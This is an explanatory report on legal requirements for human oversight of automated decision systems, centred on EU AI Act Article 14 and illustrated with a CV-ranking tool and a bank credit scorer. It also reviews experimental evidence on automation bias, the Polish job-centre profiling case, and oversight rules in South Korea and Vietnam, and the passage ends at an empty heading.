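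The case for having a person make every decision in the first place is weaker. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human decision-makers have many of the flaws people fear in machines, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often serve people better. A loan officer may be harsher before lunch and can hold prejudices that no audit will find. Experiments also give reason to doubt that human reviewers reliably catch a machine's mistakes. If the bank had to put an officer on every file, applicants would wait longer and might be treated no more fairly.

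For ordinary loans, then, the British arrangement is easier to defend than its critics allow, if the review is real and people know they can ask for it. But many won't ask, and a review comes too late for some who do. An applicant for a car loan can usually wait two weeks for an answer, while a driver whose only income comes through an app may be unable to pay the rent by then. In the driver's case, it makes sense to require a human decision before the company closes his account.

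## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It applies while engineers are still designing the system, much earlier than Article 22 of the GDPR, which helps people after a machine has made a decision about them. Other articles of the AI Act require the instructions, records and staff that overseers need.

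Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A supermarket chain uses it to rank 3,000 applicants for 40 management traineeships. Two recruiters choose whom to interview, and they have time to read about 300 CVs carefully. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

### Systems inside and outside Article 14

Some systems are high-risk because of their use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, gives CV screening as an example from the employment category. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk of harm, though a tool that ranks every job applicant by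 merit is unlikely to qualify. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirm that a provider that reaches this conclusion must document its assessment before sale.

Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Machinery used to belong to this group, but the Omnibus moved it to a list of products to which Article 14 does not directly apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028, and that law will contain the oversight rules for products such as factory robots, where a stop button is most obviously useful.

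The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. But because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sold a CV-ranking tool to both supermarkets and an army would still have to comply. Whether the army had any duties as a deployer would depend on whether recruiting soldiers is a purely military purpose.

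The Act also excludes research and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions, so Article 14 does not apply while a developer is training a model. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The provider's location makes little difference, since an American company that sells its tool in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

### Which risks the provider must plan for

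Article 14(1) requires the provider to give the system an interface suitable for overseeing it while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a CV-ranking tool, the main risk is discrimination.

The provider must consider these risks under both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its sales material. If the software company tells customers in its brochure that they need only read the top 50 CVs, it can't later claim that it expected recruiters to read them all. Foreseeable misuse includes whatever may result from predictable human behaviour, such as two busy recruiters stopping at around number 300. The company should plan for this, for example by showing recruiters a random sample of CVs from further down the list.

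Article 14(2) adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The better reading is that oversight supplements a sound product. A company that knows its tool marks people down for taking parental leave should fix the tool, and asking recruiters to watch for the problem would not be enough.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Because the provider may leave measures to the deployer, it can write instructions instead of building safeguards into the product. For example, a company that sells CV-ranking software could hide the ranking until a recruiter has recorded her own view of a few CVs. Telling recruiters in the manual to form their own view first would cost less, but they could ignore it much more easily.

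### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the overseers must be able to do. The Act does not specify how to make them possible, so the entries below are plausible examples for the CV-ranking tool.

| Overseers must be able to | The software company builds | The supermarket chain does | A likely breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it | A dashboard that flags odd patterns, with error rates for different kinds of applicant | Trains the recruiters and has someone watch the dashboard | The company knows that the tool misreads foreign degrees and keeps quiet about it |
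| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for the recruiter's view before it shows some of the scores | Allows time for this step | The company offers an "accept top 120" button and no warning |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 means similarity to past hires, not an 80% chance of success | Teaches recruiters the difference | The company labels the score "probability of success" |
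| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to open any CV, move an applicant up and undo a rejection | Lets recruiters do so without a manager's permission | The tool locks rejected files, or the chain penalises recruiters who depart from the ranking |
| Intervene or stop the system | A control that halts the ranking and holds unsent rejections | Decides who may use it and covers the work by hand | The control closes the recruiter's screen while the tool keeps sending rejections |

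The provider must deliver the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do these things, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Because the duty is to make oversight possible, the software company has not necessarily breached it if the recruiters could easily override the ranking but never do.

The provision on automation bias requires especially little, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider might try to comply by putting a line of text at the top of the screen. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk instead of only requiring awareness. They also point out that automation bias would be hard to prove, since for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased outcome. If the recruiters interview the top 120 applicants in exactly the order the tool suggests, they may be deferring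 to it, or the ranking may be good. It is hard to tell which, because nobody will find out how applicant number 2,400 would have done as a trainee.

The power to override has a different weakness when the output is a ranking, because the recruiters can correct only the mistakes they see. A loan officer who overrides a credit score has the applicant's file in front of her. The recruiters could formally move any applicant up the list, but about 2,700 are ranked too low for anyone to open their CVs. The provider could help by designing a search function or a sampling tool, and a strict authority might well expect it to, but Article 14 doesn't mention either.

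### What a stop button commits a provider to

The last of the five abilities is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A menu command should do, since the button need not be physical. Overseers need some way to act on the running system. Letting recruiters ignore the ranking isn't enough, because the Act lists disregarding the output as a separate ability.

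Whatever form the stop takes, the system must halt in a safe state. The provider therefore has to work out in advance what state the system would be in if someone interrupted it halfway through a job. Suppose the tool has ranked 1,900 of the 3,000 applicants when a recruiter notices that it is marking down everyone who took parental leave, and she stops it. Simply halting the tool would leave the 1,900 at the top of the list and the other 1,100 at the bottom without a score. If the chain had set the tool to send rejection emails overnight, they might still go out.

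A safer design would hold the emails, hide the partial ranking and list all 3,000 people in the order they applied. The Act does not define "safe state", so this is an inference from the purpose of protecting fundamental rights. But a company that had never thought about the emails would have a weak defence.

Article 14 leaves more open than who may restart the system. It sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a stop that takes effect the next morning would be good enough. That delay might be tolerable for a CV-ranking tool that runs once a week, but plainly not for a system that controls a power grid. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether the deployer must be able to stop the system without the provider's help. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, the recruiter's button may only send the company a request. The provision applies only to future use, so the chain need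 not reopen last year's rejections when it stops the tool this year.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. It is the only part of the article that an inspector could check largely by counting. If a football stadium used such a system to look for banned fans, where the law allows this, staff could not turn anyone away until two people had confirmed the match.

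The Act's logging rules support this check. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, the logs must identify the people who verified each match, so a stadium could not easily falsely claim that a second person had looked.

The exemption for some police and border uses has to come from EU or national law, so individual officers can't grant it themselves. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, police who search recorded footage also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the search's output. An exempt police force would therefore still need at least one person to review the output before making such a decision.

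The CV-ranking tool needs no second reviewer, although a wrong ranking can keep someone out of a career, which is worse than the afternoon someone may lose to a wrong match at the stadium. This is probably because the Act treats remote identification as a special danger, since it can affect anyone who walks past a camera.

### Instructions, logs and staff

The recruiters depend on the software company for most of what they know about the tool. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate, and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures. Merely recommending "human review" would almost certainly fall short, because it would not tell the chain what the reviewers should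 look for.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is probably too short for a traineeship that recruits once a year, because the chain could not compare one year's intake with the next.

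*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about roles or from poor oversight. The supermarket's log might show that a recruiter opened a shortlist at 10:02 and confirmed it at 10:04, but not whether she disagreed with any of it. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction itself. This would greatly help an investigator, but it would also put recruiters under closer surveillance, and they might respond by clicking in ways that make them look diligent.

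Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to follow the tool's instructions and assign overseers who are competent, trained and authorised, so it could not give the job to an intern who isn't allowed to change the shortlist. The chain must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. If it also used the tool to rank its own employees for promotion, it would have to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

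When the chain has to suspend the tool because of a possible risk, it must also inform the provider and the authority. The Act defines "serious incidents" to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so if the chain found that the tool had been discriminating against women, it would have to report this immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. Continuing to use the tool until the end of the hiring round would be a breach.

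The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a deployer may also take on the provider's duties if it modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. For example, a supermarket chain that sold the tool to other retailers under its own brand could be responsible for the design of the stop button.

This division of labour has drawn criticism because the provider designs oversight for workplaces it does not control. The software company, for example, cannot know whether the recruiters will have a week or an afternoon for the shortlist. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the law should hold both providers and deployers accountable. Article 26 partly addresses this criticism by making the employer responsible for its own staff. Still, each company could comply on paper while the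 oversight failed. No provision sets a minimum review time, so the chain could decide that 20 seconds per CV met the provider's instruction to allow "adequate time".

More specific instructions could close much of this gap. If the software company stated that its oversight measures worked in tests where recruiters had four minutes for each CV, a chain that allowed 20 seconds would struggle to claim that it had followed the instructions. The chain could cite Article 26(3), which preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, so it should not extend to making them pointless.

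### What counts as effective?

Article 14 does not provide a measure of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough. How often recruiters depart from the CV-ranking tool's ranking is an ambiguous measure, because a low rate could mean either careless recruiters or an accurate tool. A better test would be to plant some wrongly ranked CVs and count how many the recruiters catch, because the testers would know which rankings were wrong. Article 14 does not require such a test or set a pass mark.

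The defence for not setting a single measure in Article 14 is that it would have been wrong for most systems. An overseer may have seconds to react to a fault in a medical device but days to correct a shortlist. Technical standards can set different requirements for each situation, and standards bodies can revise them without reopening the Act. Providers do not have to follow a standard, and those that do are presumed to comply only once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

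A draft standard on human oversight now exists. The German standards institute published it for comment on 7 August 2026, and the comment period closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It remains a draft. The contents list published by DIN includes clauses on several matters that Article 14 leaves out:

- the time within which an overseer must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible
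- overload and conflict
- testing for automation bias, and not just awareness of it
- limits on the risk that may remain when the provider leaves measures to the deployer
- separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state

The draft also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. The CV-ranking tool could presumably rely mainly on retrospective review, as long as it happens before the rejections go out.

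These clauses make the defence of open wording more convincing than it was when the Act passed, because they begin to turn "effective" into things an engineer can build and test. Their effect will depend on the details, since a standard can require a test for automation bias without specifying how many errors the overseers must catch. The standard also can't determine how the supermarket chain treats its recruiters.

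Commission officials blamed long delays in developing AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced.

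The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are late too. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft deals only with classification and that guidance on how to comply will follow. The Omnibus added a requirement that the compliance guidance cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. That guidance could be more useful to the supermarket chain than the draft standard, which mainly concerns what providers must do.

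### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the rules for CV-ranking tools and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. The first reason is hard to dispute, since the comment period on the oversight standard opened only after the original deadline had passed.

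Market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Data Protection Report, 2026), although some member states still had to set up these authorities. For now, the authorities can use those powers only for the parts of the Act that already apply.

The exemption for existing systems may matter as much as the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV-ranking tool sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, and the supermarket chain using it would have no duties under Article 26 either. Such software changes often, which limits the exemption, but its provider would have a strong incentive to describe each update as minor, and to leave an outdated tool alone even when a redesign would make it fairer. Providers and deployers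 of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### Fines

Providers and deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

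If the supermarket chain has a turnover of €2 billion, its maximum fine is €60 million. If the software company is a start-up with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum is €120,000. The start-up may have hundreds of customers, and a badly designed override would affect applicants to all of them. An order to take the tool off the market is probably a more serious threat to a company of that size.

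## Do human overseers catch the errors the law expects them to catch?

Human overseers catch some of a system's errors and miss many others. They also overturn correct recommendations, so a reviewer who is fairly good at spotting mistakes can still leave a bank with more wrong decisions than its software would have made alone.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the bank's credit scorer makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a loan officer reviews them all. She corrects 20 of the wrong ones (40%) but also overturns 38 of the 950 right ones (4%). That leaves 30 of the scorer's errors plus 38 of her own, so wrong decisions rise from 50 to 68.

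The reviewer would not look careless to a manager, since she agrees with the system 94% of the time and is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong one for her review to reduce errors. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

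| Change to the example | Errors without review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| She catches 80% of wrong recommendations | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| She overturns only 1% of right ones | 50 | 20 | about 10 | about 40 |
| The scorer is wrong 20% of the time | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| The scorer is wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 4 | about 40 | about 46 |

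Doubling the share of errors the reviewer catches barely makes the review worthwhile. Making her more selective about overrides helps more. The quality of the scoring system also matters a great deal, because a reviewer who improves on a poor system can do harm when the bank replaces it with a good one, even if she works exactly as before.

The sum treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose the bank considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a bad loan. If the officer's 20 corrections were all wrongful refusals she reversed, and her 38 mistakes were all bad loans, her corrections would slightly outweigh her mistakes.

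The bank could also show her fewer files. If 100 borderline applications contained 30 of the 50 errors, and she reviewed only those 100 with the same accuracy as before, she would correct 12 errors and add about three, leaving about 41. But her accuracy might well drop, because borderline files are harder. The scorer would also have to identify the doubtful cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, warns that most systems can't accurately measure their own limits, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025).

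### Why reviewers make both kinds of mistake

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which someone follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Green (2021) reviewed the research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and noted that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and that training reduces the bias but does not remove it.

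People also reject good advice from a system, often after seeing it make a mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it produces errors like the 38 the loan officer made.

Both tendencies appear in criminal justice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode risk scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Each group plausibly leaned towards the mistake for which it expected less blame. A judge who releases someone dangerous may end up in the newspapers, while few people hear about a defendant who spent months in jail unnecessarily.

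Loss of skill takes longer to appear. If the machine handles the routine cases, people get less practice at judging them, and the cases left to them tend to be the difficult ones. Fatigue is a problem when there are many files and few errors to find. In the example, the loan officer sees 19 sound recommendations for every bad one, which makes it hard to read each file as though it might be the bad one.

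Green's more basic objection is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

### What experiments have found

Lawmakers seldom tested whether people could oversee algorithms before requiring them to do so. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test how well people worked with the algorithm before using it. His survey predates the final AI Act, and much of the evidence he reviewed concerns simple risk scores and older automation, so it tells us more about the history of the problem than about current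 systems.

In a later experiment, the European Commission's own scientists asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Participants received advice from a system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. They followed the advice in 55% of cases and were equally likely to follow it whether the system was fair or discriminatory.

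The 55% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants would have made the same choice unaided. The Commission's own summaries show this difficulty. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The second finding is more damaging for human oversight, because someone who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias, so choosing a better system helped even though its overseers could not tell it from the discriminatory one.

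HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from a simulated hiring task run by University of Washington researchers. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants' choices tended to follow it. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

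*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 studies, so its results depend less on any one unusual task. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. Most of the systems studied were not generative AI, so this result is also becoming outdated.

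The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In published research, this problem has persisted with more capable models. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are probably well behind those that companies were using in December 2026.

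The two averages make different comparisons. A bank whose officers used to decide alone will probably make better decisions once they can consult a good scorer, but a bank that could let the scorer decide alone may do worse by adding an officer. Oversight rules create a situation closer to the second. However, many of the 420 papers study tasks such as writing that involve no oversight, and the results vary enormously between experiments. These results are a reason to test a particular arrangement, but they don't settle whether it works.

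### Poland's job centres

Experiments cannot easily reproduce an employee's worries about her manager, so a scoring tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 gives a better idea of what happens in an office. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the tool scored 24 pieces of data about each unemployed person. Clerks collected many of them in a computer-based interview with fixed answers, such as the 22 allowed for a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The total score put 2% of people in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third could apply for only a very limited range of assistance, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

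The designers intended the tool to be advisory, with a clerk making the final decision. But many clerks treated the computer's category as final, and the rules made it difficult to change. Admiration for the tool does not explain this, since 44% of job centre staff in an official evaluation called it useless for their everyday work.

In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why clerks who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They examined ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions, and concluded that the reluctance depended heavily on context. Overruling the algorithm presumably left a record that a clerk might have to justify, whereas accepting its category required no explanation.

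Some clerks worked around the tool without formally overriding it, for example by adjusting a profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. An inspector who counted only formal overrides would have missed this and might have concluded that the clerks trusted the tool. The adjustments may have helped individuals, but they also hid the tool's faults from anyone who could have fixed them.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human cognition and neglected policy, organisation, professional norms and technology. The Polish case supports this, because teaching clerks about automation bias would have done little for those who already distrusted the computer but did not feel free to contradict it.

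Other institutions, not the clerks, ended the profiling. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it, and Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court found the law behind the profiling unconstitutional, and the government abandoned the tool a year later.

### The overseer as a moral crumple zone

An overseer who misses an error may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

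One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

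The operators made the accident worse by overriding a machine that was working correctly, as the loan officer does when she overturns a sound recommendation. But they were working from misleading information, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. Blaming the operators overlooked the people who had designed the control room and those who had kept the reactor running.

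Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. By the arithmetic above, human review of such a system is well worth having because there are so many errors to catch. Green argues that the department should not have been using the software at all, and that the presence of a human reviewer made its use easier to defend.

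A deployer could similarly use Article 26 of the AI Act to blame the people it assigned to oversight. An overseer given 20 seconds per file could reply that the deployer had failed in its duties to her. EU rules on platform work stop a manager from punishing a reviewer for overriding the system, but not for failing to override it.

### Is accuracy the right test?

One reply to this evidence is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. These are good reasons to give applicants a hearing if they ask for one.

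Fairness in this sense is a weaker reason to have an officer check all 1,000 recommendations, because the 18 additional wrong decisions affect people who may have gained nothing from the process. Accountability also depends on the officer being able to change the decision, and the Polish clerks often had reason to doubt that they could.

Another reply is that better design would make overseers more effective. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, citing experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In some cases, people already do well. Staff who used a child welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, perhaps because they knew things about the families that the score did not include.

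The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In several older studies that Green cites, explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, despite an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. But the 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations.

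These results may be compatible. Explanations could lead people to accept more advice in general, which improves their performance when the advice is mostly good, without helping them catch the bad advice. This reading fits the meta-analysis, which reports the benefit only in comparison with people working alone.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when each handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. The finding is only a correlation, but it supports the Dutch regulator's advice that reviewers should look beyond the algorithm's inputs.

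### Conditions for effective oversight

Researchers and regulators have tried to specify what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions, all of which must hold:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the system and the situation to judge them
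- self-control, meaning that she can act on her own judgement and keep her attention on the task
- fitting intentions, meaning that she actually wants to do the job well

A bank can provide the first by giving the officer an override function, and can partly support the second through training and information. The other two are harder for a law to guarantee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can at least make the work motivating, since people who find their role meaningful are more likely to have the right intentions.

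The EDPS set out similar conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). As Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises them, operators must be able to intervene without fear of repercussions, and they need relevant information, a clear interface, and suitable intentions and expertise. A list of technical abilities would omit protection from repercussions, which might have mattered to the Polish clerks. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) called for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepted lighter arrangements elsewhere.

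An overseer could meet nearly all of these conditions and still miss errors that leave no visible trace. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore makes effectiveness depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work. It also accounts for the risks that human intervention introduces, which lists of an overseer's abilities tend to omit.

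Green would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm was appropriate at all and show that the planned oversight worked. It would test the arrangement first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who would use it, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the AI Act that human overseers should have a role only where there is proof that they prevent harm.

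This would be expensive, and the Polish tool might still have passed a laboratory test, because volunteers have no manager watching them. Monitoring after adoption would have to catch problems that laboratory tests miss.

Green thinks the right response when overseers fail the test depends on the decision, though a company might take the result as permission to remove them. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he accepts mostly automated decisions. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would leave it to people alone. On that view, a failed test at the bank might justify letting the scorer decide small car loans by itself, while a failed test of a tool that decides which families to investigate for child abuse would be a reason to stop using the tool.

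## What do laws outside the European Union require?

Laws outside the EU differ mainly over when a person has to be involved. South Korea and Vietnam require companies to be able to intervene in a running system. Canada's federal government and several American states reserve certain decisions for a person from the start. Brazil, China, California and Colorado give people rights against automated decisions but don't always require a person to be involved.

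### The ability to intervene in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, in the translation used by the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These areas include nuclear safety, drinking water, student assessment, hiring and loans, according to CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

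The Act doesn't explain what supervision involves. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a non-binding guideline on the duties of companies that offer high-impact AI, sets out the more detailed rules. A presidential decree requires these companies to publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system, and to keep records of their compliance for five years. A ministerial notice adds regular checks, training, criteria for when people should intervene, and a way to halt or change the system immediately, such as an emergency stop. But under the Act the minister can only recommend that companies follow the notice.

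Publishing a name gives a refused applicant someone to contact. It could also make that employee the system's moral crumple zone.

The guideline does not require someone to monitor the system around the clock. A company may assign oversight to an existing employee, as long as that person has clear authority to step in immediately and clear criteria for doing so. In a sample document, a person approves any financial transaction of a billion won (roughly $700,000) or more and steps in when the system's confidence falls below a set threshold.

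A company that builds a service on someone else's system can rely on the developer's risk management, explanations and user protection if it makes no major changes to the system. The decree doesn't let the company rely on the developer for human supervision, so it has to arrange its own. This is sensible, because the developer isn't there to supervise the system where the company uses it.

However, the Act may exclude many of the organisations that the EU calls deployers. It binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, explains that someone who only uses AI output to make their own content is a "user", not an AI business. By the same reasoning, a supermarket chain that buys a CV-ranking tool for its own hiring might have no duty to supervise it.

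Enforcement is mild. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation, and a company that defies the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Poor supervision is not itself listed as a ground for a fine. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Official documents quoted in an IAPP commentary describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

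Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, is worded more broadly. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, includes a general principle that people must be able to oversee and intervene in "all decisions and actions" of AI systems. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design for human oversight and intervention, and deployers to preserve the ability to intervene during use.

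Article 7 also prohibits anyone from "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the oversight mechanisms that the law requires. A manager would clearly breach this by disconnecting a stop control, and might also breach it by having staff sign off on reviews they never carried out. Design rules tend to miss the second kind of failure.

The law lets the government set the fines, but it makes deployers of high-risk systems liable for damage even if they followed every rule. They can try to recover the money from the provider or developer. This liability may give a bank a stronger reason to supervise its credit-scoring system than any likely fine, although supervising it well would not excuse the bank from paying for damage.

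Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes Vietnam's list of 46 high-risk systems, 31 of them in transport. Employment is not one of the six sectors. A credit scorer that makes lending decisions is listed if it operates "without independent approval by credit officers". This gives banks an incentive to add an officer, which would apparently take the scorer off the list, though that largely depends on how strictly the authorities interpret "independent". The EU treats the scorer as high-risk either way, which is safer because reviewers often miss errors.

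Existing high-risk systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then they may keep running unless an authority finds a serious risk and orders a stop.

### Decisions reserved for a person

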